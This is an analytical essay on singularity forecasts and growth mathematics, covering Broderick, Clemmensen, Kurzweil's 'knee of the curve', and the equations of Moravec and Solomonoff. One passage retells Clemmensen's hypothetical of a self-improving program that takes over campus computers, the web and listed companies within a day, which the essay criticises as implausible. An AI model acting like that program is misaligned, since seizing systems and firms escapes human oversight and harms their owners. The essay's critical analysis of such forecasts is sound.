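Broderick asked whether such curves were artifacts of joining points that stand for quite different things. He also wondered why the curve for computing power per dollar was so smooth when nobody could predict what the next laboratory would find. His answer was that an exponential is the simplest curve to try after a straight line. This doesn't explain why the points should lie close to the exponential people choose.

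He made up a "bogosity" scale to rate how far he believed such claims. It measures wishful thinking, nonsense and occasionally fraud. The flat Earth scores 10 and cold fusion about 9. Evolution, relativity and quantum theory score zero, "for this year, at any rate". The supposed climb of science towards a singularity gets a 5, the same provisional score he gives parapsychology.

Broderick had more confidence in Moore's law, and offered unusual evidence for it. Finding large primes takes a lot of calculation, so the size of the largest known prime is a rough measure of computing power. An early computer found a prime with 79 digits in 1951. The record reached 378,632 digits in September 1996, 909,525 in January 1998 and more than two million in June 1999. Broderick wrote that the last jump was equivalent to doubling the prime every eleven seconds for sixteen months.

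The arithmetic is correct, but it measures the size of the record prime when it should measure its length in digits. Each extra digit makes a number ten times larger, so a million extra digits amount to more than three million doublings. The work of testing a number grows far more slowly, roughly with the square of its length. Between 1951 and 1999, the length of the record prime doubled about every three and a quarter years.

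Broderick concluded that the trend was speeding up, but he also observed that the records formed a remarkably straight line on a logarithmic plot, which means that the growth rate was constant. The records of the late 1990s did come faster than the long-run average, but the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search had just begun to pool volunteers' computers. The faster pace may therefore reflect more computers joining the search rather than better chips.

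Broderick used a method from Greg Jones, an aerospace engineer, to estimate a nearly 80 per cent chance that a three-million-digit prime would be found by November 2001. The volunteers found a prime of just over four million digits that month. But record primes did not keep growing at their earlier long-run rate. The volunteers' October 2024 record has about 41 million digits, so the number of digits has taken nearly six years to double, on average, since 1999.

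Some people expect exponential change but not a Spike. In 1996 the US Air Force released a 3,300-page study of the world in 2025, with six scenarios. In the most futuristic, technological change is "exponential", nations lose power in a scramble for wealth, and the armed forces struggle with threats in cyberspace. Broderick, who evidently wanted more than exponential change, complained that none of the six scenarios included "truly discontinuous technologies".

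### Clemmensen's last threshold

Clemmensen argued for such a discontinuity. He held that progress speeds up because more trained people contribute to it and because supplying the essentials of life takes less and less of their effort. Some inventions, such as the printing press and the computer, also make everyone's thinking more efficient, and he called these thresholds. Between thresholds progress is exponential, and each threshold raises the exponent. He described this as an analogy and "not a rigorous or even a non-rigorous mathematical model".

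The last threshold differs from the others because it lets us produce the equivalent of many more thresholds in quick succession. At that point, Clemmensen wrote, the curve will change "from an exponential to a hyper-exponential". He denied that this would be a true mathematical singularity, but thought progress would be too fast for the distinction to matter in practice.

His description does not quite support the denial. Suppose each threshold doubles the growth rate. If thresholds arrive at regular intervals, growth is roughly double exponential, which never reaches infinity. If the intervals also halve each time, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, as a hyperbola does. "Very rapid succession" could mean either. When someone asked about population curves that seem to reach infinity, Clemmensen (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, sensibly took the infinity as a sign that the trend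 must soon change.

He also imagined how somebody might cross the last threshold. At two in the morning, a student at MIT connects a decision-support program to a knowledge base and, as a test, has the system improve its own design. It succeeds, so he uses the new version to improve the operating system and then his hacking program. By about four he is taking over the campus computers, and by six his program is running on the whole web. At the end of the trading day he controls a collection of companies on the New York Stock Exchange.

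Broderick remarked that this looks like an ordinary person with a powerful tool. Clemmensen counted the student and his computers together as the superintelligence because he defined intelligence narrowly, as the ability to design and build better computer hardware and software. Good's intelligence explosion requires only this ability. But the story assumes that every round of improvement succeeds and leaves plenty of room for the next. On fixed hardware, improvement cannot continue for long, since any task needs some minimum number of operations.

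The economist Robin Hanson called the idea "wishful thinking", because people had been connecting computers to the internet for years without any conspicuous take-off. Max More, another contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because he thought even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower minds.

### Can anyone forecast the date?

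Clemmensen predicted in 1996 that a superintelligence would emerge from the internet before 1 May 2006. He later thought he had lost the paper containing this prediction, until Broderick (2002), in *Paths to the Singularity*, posted his own copy. By then Clemmensen had decided that nobody could logically agree with him, or with anyone else who named a date ten years ahead. He argued that if technology advances exponentially or faster, most of the change that brings about the singularity will happen in the last year before it. Broderick thought the date preposterous but found the argument persuasive.

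It is easy to check with numbers. Suppose that the singularity requires 1,024 times our present capacity, whatever exactly "capacity" means:

| Doubling time | Share of the final level added in the last year | Time to reach 1,024 times | Delay if the required level is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 75% | 5 years | 1.7 years |
| 1 year | 50% | 10 years | 3.3 years |
| 18 months | 37% | 15 years | 5 years |
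| 2 years | 29% | 20 years | 6.6 years |

Even if capacity doubles more than once a year, which would make Clemmensen's premise true, his conclusion does not follow. With annual doubling, capacity is 512 times its present level after nine years and 1,024 times after ten. Half of the final capacity is added in the last year, but anyone who knew the required level and could rely on the trend could predict the date at the outset. A mistake about the required level would shift that date less if growth were faster.

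In practice nobody knows the required level or whether the trend will hold. These are good reasons to distrust a date, but they would apply equally if growth were linear. Stine's date of 1982 failed because people stopped travelling faster, regardless of how much of the curve lay in its final year. Clemmensen's premise that most of the necessary knowledge does not exist until the last year supports a different conclusion, that nobody can describe that knowledge ten years earlier, even if they can work out when it will arrive.

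The dates in the book have not been accurate so far. No self-improving superintelligence had emerged from the internet by May 2006. Vinge told his 1995 audience that some fans of the singularity had formed a "2014 Club", and added with a smile that the exact day was 13 May. That day also passed without a superintelligence. Broderick gave Vinge's expectation as "perhaps 2025 or 2030", which is narrower than the range of 2005 to 2030 in Vinge's paper. Of those two years, only 2025 has passed.

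Broderick's own dates were more cautious. In 1998 he reported that a number of scientists expected the singularity around 2050, or perhaps as early as 2020, and he ruled out the next decade. In the 2001 edition the early date was 2030, ten years later. A date could mark the arrival of a machine, or a steep stretch of a curve if someone specifies how steep. But Broderick said the Spike would recede like a horizon as we approached, so it makes little sense to predict when we will reach it.

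Broderick (2012) returned to the horizon in *Terrible Angels*, an article on the singularity in science fiction. He described a disappointing new century, with the last space shuttle on its way to a museum and the world's economies close to disaster, but conceded that all this might be "just a momentary blip in a curve of change". According to a passage quoted in the online thread *Damien Broderick paper*, if Vinge was right, progress would be a chain of S-curves with "no pattern of reasoned expectation to be mapped", only opacity. The shape of the curve does not imply this, because if a chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential, its total is easy to project for as long as the chain continues.

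## What is Kurzweil's knee of the curve, and does an exponential curve have one?

Kurzweil's knee is a stage on a smooth curve, a milder idea than the break in history that Vinge and Broderick expected. The knee is part of his theory of why technology speeds up, which he calls the law of accelerating returns.

### The law of accelerating returns

In his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns", Kurzweil treated technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He argued that in both, each stage supplies the tools for building the next. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, for example, and better computers let them do it faster. The rate of progress therefore keeps rising, in his view exponentially. The "returns" are whatever the process yields, such as computing power for a given price, and he expects these to grow exponentially too.

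In a second feedback loop, people invest more in improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Kurzweil thinks this makes growth double exponential. His law also includes a chain of S-curves, in which new methods take over from exhausted ones.

The usual objection is that growth uses up its resources, as when rabbits reached Australia and multiplied until food and space ran short. Kurzweil replied that an evolutionary process draws on two almost unlimited resources. One is the growing stock of tools it has already produced. The other is the variety of its surroundings, which in technology means human ingenuity and changing markets. He accepted that matter and energy can support only so much computing, but did not expect anyone to approach that limit this century.

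The first loop is a good reason to expect acceleration, but like Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, it does not show what kind. If every improvement is harder to find than the last, better tools may only keep progress steady. The case for Kurzweil's law therefore depends more on the historical data than on the mechanism.

In 2001 Kurzweil applied the law to all of technology. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) gives a narrower, more testable version, in which information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. By his figures, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had in 2005, after inflation. That is between 13 and 14 doublings, or one about every sixteen months. In 2001 he had put the doubling time at one year and expected it to keep shrinking, so the newer figure supports the first loop better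 than the second.

Kurzweil also claimed in 2005 that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. One gets this figure by applying the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years. The more serious difficulty is that it is unclear how anyone would measure a year's worth of progress.

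### The definition and the graph

In the same book, Kurzweil defined the knee as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. He applied the term to two trends, the capacity of information technology and the rate at which people replace one fundamental technical approach with another, and wrote that both were "beginning to reach" the knee. He explained that exponential growth is almost unnoticeable at first but turns "explosive and profoundly transformative" beyond the knee.

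A graph on that page compares a straight line with an exponential curve and labels the "knee of curve". The horizontal axis shows time from 0 to 10, and the vertical axis shows "technology capability" from 0 to 160. Neither axis has a unit, so the graph can illustrate what Kurzweil means by a knee, but readers cannot use it to locate one in any real technology.

Kurzweil defines the knee by what people notice, which need not happen where the curve appears to bend, as the word "knee" suggests. A blogger who heard him speak that October tried to combine the two ideas in *Kurzweil @ Microsoft* (2005). The post's graph of exponential growth has a "knee point" at about 9 on the horizontal axis, where everybody wakes up and realizes that the growth was never linear. The blogger then plotted the same data over a shorter time to illustrate how people can come to doubt that the growth is exponential.

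### Rice and water lilies

Kurzweil likes to explain exponential growth with the story of the inventor of chess, which he told in 2001. The inventor asks the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, doubling with each square. Halfway across the board, the inventor has about 4 billion grains, the crop of one large field, and the emperor begins to take notice. The full board would take 18 million trillion grains. Kurzweil estimated that growing them would take rice fields covering twice the surface of the Earth, oceans included. He added that computers were then about halfway across the board, because their performance had doubled slightly more than 32 times since the Second World War.

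He means the story as a warning that a modest start is a poor guide to what follows. But the growth does not change at the halfway line. Every square, the fifth as much as the thirty-third, holds one grain more than all the earlier squares put together. By the thirty-third, though, the amount of rice is large even for an emperor.

As far as we know, computing also has no equivalent of the chessboard's last square. In March 2025 Kurzweil told an audience in Barcelona that the computation one can buy for a constant dollar had grown 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939, according to a transcript on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*. That is 56 doublings, which would put computers on the 57th square, although he used a slightly different measure in 2001. It would be odd to conclude from the seven remaining squares that computing has only seven doublings left.

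In Kurzweil's 2005 parable, the lily pads on a lake double in number every few days. The owner watches for months and sees only tiny patches. With less than 1 per cent of the lake covered, he decides it is safe to go on holiday, and comes home a few weeks later to a covered lake and dead fish. Seven doublings were enough to cover the lake, because they multiplied the pads by 128. Kurzweil is criticizing people who judge a trend by its present size and ignore its growth rate. If the owner had counted the pads twice, a week apart, he could have worked out when they would cover the lake.

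The Human Genome Project is Kurzweil's favourite real example. He told Fortune that seven years into the fifteen-year project, only 1 per cent of the work was done and critics called it impossible. Seven annual doublings then completed it. According to the magazine, he believes that humanity is near the same 1 per cent point in its technological growth. That percentage can be calculated for a genome because its length is known, as a lake's area is, but nobody can recognize 1 per cent of technological growth without some idea of what 100 per cent would be.

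### Why the curve itself has no knee

The exponential in the table of growth curves starts at 2 and doubles every two years, so moving ten years along it multiplies every value by 32 and changes nothing else. If we graph different ten-year stretches at the same size, each filling the page and with the vertical axis starting at zero, the graphs differ only in the numbers on their axes. If one graph seems to have a knee, they all have it in the same place on the page. The knee therefore cannot belong to any particular date, even though the curve has a fixed doubling time.

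The writer Kevin Kelly applied this reasoning to the singularity in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. He argued that if the singularity is the nearly vertical stretch at the end of an exponential on an ordinary plot, people will find one wherever they end the plot. He reproduced graphs by Philip Winston, the first of which seems to go vertical in thirty years. When Winston extends the curve by ten years, the stretch that looked vertical is almost flat, and a new vertical stretch appears at the right-hand edge.

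Kelly's conclusion that the singularity is "meaningless" is fair if the singularity is only a steep line on a graph. But Vinge's singularity requires a mind more intelligent than ours, and extending a graph doesn't change when one would arrive.

Kurzweil's knee consists of nothing else if we look for it in the shape of the line. Suppose we define it as the point where the curve reaches a tenth of the graph's height. Tenfold growth takes log₂ 10 doublings, which is about 3.3, or 6.6 years in this example. The knee is therefore always 6.6 years before the right-hand edge:

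| Graph ends at | Value at the right-hand edge | A tenth of that value | Date of the "knee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | 64 | 6.4 | year 3.4 |
| Year 20 | 2,048 | 205 | year 13.4 |
| Year 30 | 65,536 | 6,554 | year 23.4 |
| Year 40 | about 2.1 million | about 210,000 | year 33.4 |

Choosing a different fraction of the graph's height would only change the knee's distance from the edge. At 1 per cent of the height, for example, the knee is 6.6 doublings before the edge. On a graph that ends today, the knee is always in the recent past. Anyone can put today at the 10 per cent knee by extending the graph 3.3 doublings into the future.

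People still read graphs this way. *Has the singularity begun?*, a 2026 newsletter from Rational Optimist Society, describes several charts as a long flat line followed by a "whoosh", and tells readers they are living in the whoosh. One chart shows the length of tasks that AI can complete, which doubles about every four months by the newsletter's figures. If that pace is steady, the line reaches a tenth of its final height about 13 months before the chart ends, whichever year that is.

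A more careful approach is to look for the point where the curve bends most sharply, which is where its curvature is greatest. If the exponential *y* = *A*e^(*kt*) has slope *s*, the slope grows at the rate *ks*, so the curvature is *ks*/(1 + *s*²)^(3/2). The curvature is small at first, where the curve is almost flat, and small again later, where the curve is steep but almost straight, so it has a maximum in between. Setting the derivative with respect to *s* to zero gives 1 + *s*² = 3*s*², so the curve bends most sharply where its slope is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

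This looks like a knee with an exact position. But a slope is a number of units gained per unit of time, and we choose both units. Here is the date of the sharpest bend for the same growth measured in four ways:

| Quantity counted in | Time counted in | Date of the sharpest bend |
|---|---|---|
| Single units | Years | three weeks after year 0 |
| Single units | Months | year 7.2 |
| Thousands of units | Years | year 20 |
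| Thousandths of a unit | Years | about 20 years before year 0 |

If the quantity were computer speed, changing the unit from calculations per second to thousands of calculations per second would delay the knee by twenty years, even though the computers would be the same.

The argument applies only to plain exponentials. If a curve's doubling time shrinks, it shrinks whatever axes are chosen, so one could define the knee as, say, the year in which the doubling time falls below twelve months. In 2001 Kurzweil believed that computing grew this way, but his definition of the knee does not mention the doubling time.

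### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answered Kelly in May 2006 and conceded that "an exponential looks the same everywhere". He maintained that growth still becomes explosive "once the curve reaches transformative levels". His evidence was the internet's early growth, in which later doublings changed daily life although they came no faster than earlier ones.

On this account, a knee is the point where a smooth curve passes a threshold that something else sets. The emperor takes notice when the amount of rice becomes large compared with his harvest, and the fish die when the pads cover the lake. One of Kurzweil's better examples is the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who scorned computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer in 1997. Kurzweil says computing power doubled every year in between. The loss came then because machines had passed the strength of the best human player, and no one could have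 learned this from the curve for computing power. People could name this threshold in advance and use a match to test whether a computer had crossed it.

Revised this way, the knee is a meaningful idea, but anyone who uses it has to specify the threshold and how to measure it. Otherwise, any year in which technology seems exciting could count as the knee.

Kurzweil defines the knee as the point where the trend becomes noticeable, which suggests that the threshold is public attention. He often attributes people's surprise to their habit of forecasting in straight lines, and Long Now (2005) quotes him saying that they mistake short sections of an exponential for straight lines. But this habit cannot produce a knee on its own, because the forecast is wrong by the same factor on every part of the curve. If somebody projects the present slope forward for five doubling times, the forecast is about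 4.5 times the present level, while the true figure is 32 times, so the forecast is always too low by a factor of about seven. People notice the mistake only when the amounts are large enough for them to care about.

The attention a technology gets is also a poor guide to how far it has progressed. Kurzweil points out that internet use grew smoothly through the boom and bust around 2000, while share prices first rose far beyond any reasonable expectation. Investors had also overvalued railways in the 1830s. Kelly thought that people might not notice the most important transitions while living through them. The first people to acquire language, for instance, probably saw no sudden change, in which case one of the greatest changes in human history had no knee in Kurzweil's sense.

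Counting users would be better. In the same chapter, Kurzweil says a technology has reached mass adoption when a quarter of the population of the advanced countries uses it. The threshold is arbitrary, but anyone can check whether a technology has reached it, and the answer does not depend on how somebody draws the graph.

Another candidate is the capacity of the brain. In *The Singularity*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated that all human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second, a million times as many as all the machines that existed then. He expected machines to catch up around 2030. A factor of a million is 20 doublings, so the date implies a doubling time of about a year and a half.

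The computation needed to reproduce the functions of one brain is a proper threshold, though estimates of it differ. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil put it at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations per second. At one doubling every sixteen months, that hundredfold range shifts the date by about nine years. A bigger problem is that passing the threshold might not change anything. Kurzweil agrees that a machine with the capacity of a brain also needs the right software.

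The third candidate is the economy. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), the economist John Quiggin argues that a great deal depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. If the elasticity is exactly 1, people buy just enough extra computation to offset each fall in price, so total spending stays the same. As computation gets cheaper, spending rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

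With Kurzweil's 11,200-fold fall in the price of computation since 2005, a small difference in elasticity has a large effect on spending. Other things being equal, an elasticity of 1.2 would have multiplied spending on computation by about 6.5, while an elasticity of 0.8 would have cut it to about 15 per cent of its old level. According to Quiggin, the elasticity has been so close to 1 for decades that information technology's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant. As long as that continues, computing power can keep doubling without increasing that share.

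Quiggin thinks superintelligent agents would change this, because AI would then grow fast enough to take over. In November 2026 he found it slightly more plausible that AI would transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others largely unchanged, but he said nobody can tell for sure.

### Has the knee moved?

In 2001 Kurzweil placed computers just past the middle of the chessboard, where the emperor begins to take notice. In 2005 he said that the two trends were beginning to reach the knee and that humanity was "in the early stages of this transition". In his 2024 book, he wrote that we had entered the "sharply steepening part" of the curve in the early 2020s and that the transition was entering its culmination. A year later, he told an audience in Barcelona that "We're at the knee of the curve" and that AI was about to change their lives forever.

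These statements are hard to reconcile if the knee is a place on the curve for computing power. By Kurzweil's figures, a dollar bought more than 11,000 times as much computing in the early 2020s as in 2005. On a graph 20 centimetres tall that ended in the early 2020s, the curve in 2005 would be less than a fiftieth of a millimetre above the axis, so nobody would mark a knee there.

He has a better defence for the other trend, the overall rate of progress, although nobody knows how to measure it. If that rate doubles once a decade, it doubled only twice between 2005 and 2025, and a knee could reasonably last that long.

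The statements are easier to defend if each refers to a different threshold. The internet had become part of everyday life by 2005, and Kurzweil's examples in 2024 include language models that tens of millions of people had used or soon would. On that reading, every important technology has its own knee and there will be more of them, so the phrase "the knee of the curve" is misleading.

His predictions for particular years have been more stable. An article by the Russian news agency РИА Новости, *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (March 2026), quotes him as saying that when something keeps doubling, its progress seems to begin suddenly. It gives his dates as 2029 for a machine that can pass for human in conversation and 2045 for the singularity. A Hungarian report, ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (September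 2026), says he still holds to both. He gave the same dates in 2005, when he described the knee as just beginning.

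## Does Kurzweil's mathematics lead to a singularity?

Kurzweil's mathematics does not lead to a mathematical singularity. He wrote several equations for the growth of knowledge and computing power, and the ones he accepts give finite values at every date. But a small change to any of them produces a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and his main reason for rejecting infinity also counts against his own curve.

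### Knowledge and computing power

Kurzweil set out the equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. In them, *W* stands for the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and *V* for the speed of computation that a given sum of money buys. The expression d*W*/d*t* means the rate at which *W* grows. The simplest model makes two assumptions:

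1. Computing power is proportional to knowledge: *V* = *c*₁*W*.
2. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power: d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*. Knowledge grows by the same percentage every year, so the solution is an exponential, *W* = *W*₀e^(*c*₁*c*₂*t*).

Kurzweil believed that computing had grown faster than this, so he added a third quantity, *N*, for the resources devoted to computing. He assumed that *N* grows exponentially and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to *N* times *V*. The annual percentage growth in knowledge then also rises exponentially, which makes *W* a double exponential of the form exp(*b*e^(*ct*)), where exp(*x*) means e^*x*.

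Kurzweil also fitted a double exponential to the calculators and computers of the twentieth century. In his formula, $1,000 buys 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11) calculations per second. This implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, 14 months in 2000 and eight months in 2049, when $1,000 would buy as much computing power as all human brains together. The doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. From 2005 to 2023 the formula gives a rise of about 220,000-fold, some twenty times what he later reported.

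The weak point in Kurzweil's equations is that they make investment, *N*, a function of time alone. In his account of the law of accelerating returns, people invest more in computing because it has become more cost-effective, so *N* should depend on *V*. If *N* is proportional to *V*, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to *W*² and becomes infinite at a finite date. This also happens, though later, if each doubling of *V* raises investment by just 10 per cent. Taken literally, the feedback loop he described in words therefore leads to a singularity, although his equations do not.

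### Moravec's equations

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had already found equations with this property. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power, so that *V* = exp(*W*). A better sorting algorithm might halve the computation a task needs, for example, and a new kind of circuit might fit twice as many components into the same space. Together they give a fourfold gain. He then considered who does the research:

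- If people do all of it at a steady pace, d*W*/d*t* = 1 and *V* = e^*t*. This is an ordinary exponential, like Moore's law.
- If computers do all of it, d*W*/d*t* = *V* and *V* = −1/*t*. Here *t* is negative and counts up to zero, when *V* becomes infinite.
- If people keep working and computers gradually overtake them, d*W*/d*t* = 1 + *V* and *V* = 1/(e^(−*t*) − 1). The curve begins as an exponential and also becomes infinite at *t* = 0.

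In the third case, computers contribute as much as people when *V* reaches 1, and the curve goes to infinity exactly one of the old doubling times later. If human researchers had been doubling computing power every two years, infinity would come only two years after parity. Moravec also warned that an observer might mistake the second curve for an exponential when *t* is around −1.

He thought *V* = exp(*W*) was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete and searching through more knowledge may take more computation. But the weaker assumption *V* = exp(√*W*) still produced a singularity. *V* = *W* gave only exponential growth. To his surprise, *V* = *W*² produced a singularity again. He suggested that this could happen if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge, as in Kurzweil's model with *N* proportional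 to *V*.

Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil discussed such equations in letters, which came out in 2003 as *Singularity Math Trialogue*. That October, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, worked out what happens between *W* and *W*². If *W* starts at 1 and d*W*/d*t* = *W*^*a*, it becomes infinite at *t* = 1/(*a* − 1) for any *a* above 1. The table translates this into years for a quantity that starts out growing at the pace of a two-year doubling time:

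| Exponent *a* | Time until infinity | Growth by half that time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 years | 2-fold |
| 1.5 | 5.8 years | 4-fold |
| 1.1 | 29 years | about 1,000-fold |
| 1.01 | 289 years | about 10³⁰-fold |
| 1 | never | |

An asymptote does not always matter in practice. With an exponent of 1.01, the quantity grows by a factor of 10³⁰ in the first 144 years, and something would surely have stopped it by then. With an exponent of 2, the quantity has only doubled halfway to the asymptote, so an observer would have seen nothing unusual up to that point.

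A more recent model shows why past data may not help at all. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, assumed that AI improves exponentially while people design it and hyperbolically once it is good enough to take over the design. His example supposes that human intelligence is 100 times the level of AI and that AI doubles every 18 months. AI would then match human intelligence in ten years and become infinite about two years later. A tenfold error in the starting gap would move the date by less than five years. But the curve is a plain exponential for the first ten years whatever happens afterwards, and Kendiukhov acknowledges that nobody can work out the later equation from this trend alone.

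### The logarithm that keeps growth finite

Kurzweil's appendix includes Moravec's result for powers above 1. To get growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite, he proposed a different equation:

d*W*/d*t* = *W* + *W* ln *W*

The natural logarithm, ln *W*, grows far more slowly than *W*. Kurzweil justified using it by comparing knowledge to a network. Bob Metcalfe, who invented the Ethernet standard for connecting computers, had suggested that the value of a network is proportional to *n*², where *n* is the number of users. Kurzweil thought this was too high, since an internet twice the size would be worth more to him but not twice as much. He took the value to each user to be proportional to ln *n*, which makes the value of the whole network proportional to *n* ln *n*.

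This choice determines whether there is a singularity, because Metcalfe's rule would put *W*² in the equation and produce one. Kurzweil wrote that the logarithm can be shown to be a reasonable estimate, but he did not show this in the appendix. It would also be hard to establish by measurement. When a network grows from a thousand users to a billion, ln *n* triples, but so does *n*^0.08. If the second formula were correct, the extra term would be *W*^1.08, and the equation would again have a singularity.

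Kurzweil gave the solution of his equation, d*W*/d*t* = *W* + *W* ln *W*, as exp(e^*t*), which is slightly wrong. That function solves d*W*/d*t* = *W* ln *W*. Substituting *u* = ln *W* into the full equation and dividing by *W* gives d*u*/d*t* = 1 + *u*. If *W* starts at 1, *u* starts at 0, so *u* = e^*t* − 1 and *W* = exp(e^*t* − 1). Moravec had the correct solution in 2003. The two functions differ only by a constant factor of e, so the error does not affect Kurzweil's conclusion.

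Here is his double exponential next to an ordinary exponential and a hyperbola. All three start at 1 and initially grow at the same rate:

| *t* | Exponential, e^*t* | Double exponential, exp(e^*t* − 1) | Hyperbola, 1/(1 − *t*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 5.57 | infinite |
| 2 | 7.39 | 595 | none |

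The double exponential and the hyperbola are still less than 5 per cent apart halfway to the asymptote, and few measurements of technological progress are that accurate. Kurzweil wrote that the trends to date match a double exponential, but a fit to early data is only weak evidence against a hyperbola.

His other reason was that he found it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge", given that matter and energy appear to be finite. This is a good reason to think that nothing will reach infinity, but finite resources would stop a double exponential too. According to his fitted formula, by about 2122 a computer costing $1,000 would perform 10⁸⁰ calculations per second, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe. Any of these curves has to level off eventually, and until then a hyperbola might be the better description.

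Moravec found that Kurzweil's equation is only just on the finite side. If the logarithmic factor is squared, so that d*W*/d*t* = *W*(1 + ln *W*)², the solution becomes exp(*t*/(1 − *t*)), which is infinite at *t* = 1. It is easiest to see why by looking at how long each doubling takes:

| Growth rate, d*W*/d*t* | Time for the *n*th doubling | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | always the same | infinite |
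| *W* ln *W* | roughly proportional to 1/*n* | infinite |
| *W*(ln *W*)² | roughly proportional to 1/*n*² | finite |
| *W*^1.1 | 7 per cent less than the one before | finite |
| *W*² | half the one before | finite |

The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … eventually exceeds any number, though it grows very slowly. A thousand terms add up to about 7.5 and a million terms to about 14.4. But the sum 1 + ¼ + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never exceeds 1.65. So whether there is a singularity depends on how fast the doubling times shrink.

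Ord states the test for any growth rate *f*(*A*), where *A* is the capability of an AI system. A small step d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*), and the curve has an asymptote if the times for all the steps up to infinity have a finite sum. Ord arrived at *A* log *A* before discovering that Kurzweil had proposed it, and he gives a more concrete reason for it. Suppose *A* is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to log *A* because they learn a little from one another. Their combined output is then proportional to *A* log *A*. He adds that this is a narrow zone, and that growth could easily fall out of it if researchers duplicated each other's work or new ideas became harder to find.

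### Fourteen years, then seven

One passage in *The Singularity Is Near* seems to predict a mathematical singularity. Kurzweil wrote that the progress of the twentieth century equaled about twenty years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The next twenty years' worth would take fourteen years, until 2014, and the same amount again would take only seven.

If the series continued with 3½ years, 1¾ years and so on, it would add up to 28 years, and progress would be infinite by 2028. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess continued the halving for fifteen steps, until all the technological change of the twentieth century fitted into about eight hours. He called the result absurd and blamed the nature of exponential trends.

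But a series of halvings like this is not an exponential trend. The actual rule, which Kurzweil repeated in an essay for the website Edge, is that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the rate is 1 in the year 2000, it is 2^(*t*/10) after *t* years, and the total progress since 2000 is 14.4 × (2^(*t*/10) − 1) years' worth. Setting this equal to 20, 40, 60 and so on gives the dates in the right-hand column:

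| Twenty years' worth of progress | If the time keeps halving | If the rate doubles every decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 14 years, to 2014 | 12.5 years, to 2012 |
| 2nd | 7 years, to 2021 | 6.6 years, to 2019 |
| 3rd | 3.5 years, to 2024 | 4.5 years, to 2023 |
| 4th | 1.75 years, to 2026 | 3.4 years, to 2027 |
| 15th | about 8 hours, in 2028 | about 11 months, to 2044 |

The first two rows are similar enough that Kurzweil may have rounded. After that the columns diverge, because under Kurzweil's rule the rate doubles every ten calendar years. If the halving continues, the rate instead doubles after every twenty years' worth of *progress*, which takes less and less time.

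Both versions correspond to equations in the appendix. Kurzweil's rule is the simple exponential, which delivers equal amounts of progress at intervals that shrink roughly as 1/*n*. Halving the intervals is equivalent to d*W*/d*t* = *C*^*W*, where *C* is a constant greater than 1. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he showed that *W* goes to infinity at *t* = 1/ln *C* under this equation, then rejected the equation along with those using powers of *W*.

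Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years of progress for the twenty-first century confirms that he did not mean the halving to continue, since continued halving would make the total infinite by 2028. However, he sometimes claimed more than a fixed doubling time. An essay that Kurzweil (2020) reproduced in *celebrating*, a web page for the book's fifteenth anniversary, adds that the rate of acceleration is itself growing exponentially. This would shorten the later intervals in the right-hand column, but progress would still be finite at every date.

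Bess's second argument also works against Kurzweil's rule. In a nuclear explosion, each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms, so the reaction doubles again and again until the fuel runs out or the explosion blows it apart. Bess concluded that every real exponential eventually exhausts or disrupts itself. This is probably right, but a chain reaction can double enough times to destroy a city before it ends, and technology could likewise transform the world before its growth stops.

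### Solomonoff's model and the time each round takes

The halving sequence is a misreading of Kurzweil, but it is a reasonable model of computers that do the research on faster computers. The hyperbola in the table of growth curves is Ord's simplified version of Solomonoff's 1985 model of such research. Its doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which never add up to more than four.

In the original, Solomonoff was mainly concerned with how many AI researchers people could afford. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used *c* for the size of the computer science community, including machines, and set it to 1 when there were only people. He used *x* for the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. The model has two equations:

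1. d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*. The community grows as fast as people buy machines for it, where *R* is the rate of spending.
2. d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *kc*. The more researchers there are, the faster computing gets cheaper. He chose *k* so that the human community alone would halve the cost every four years.

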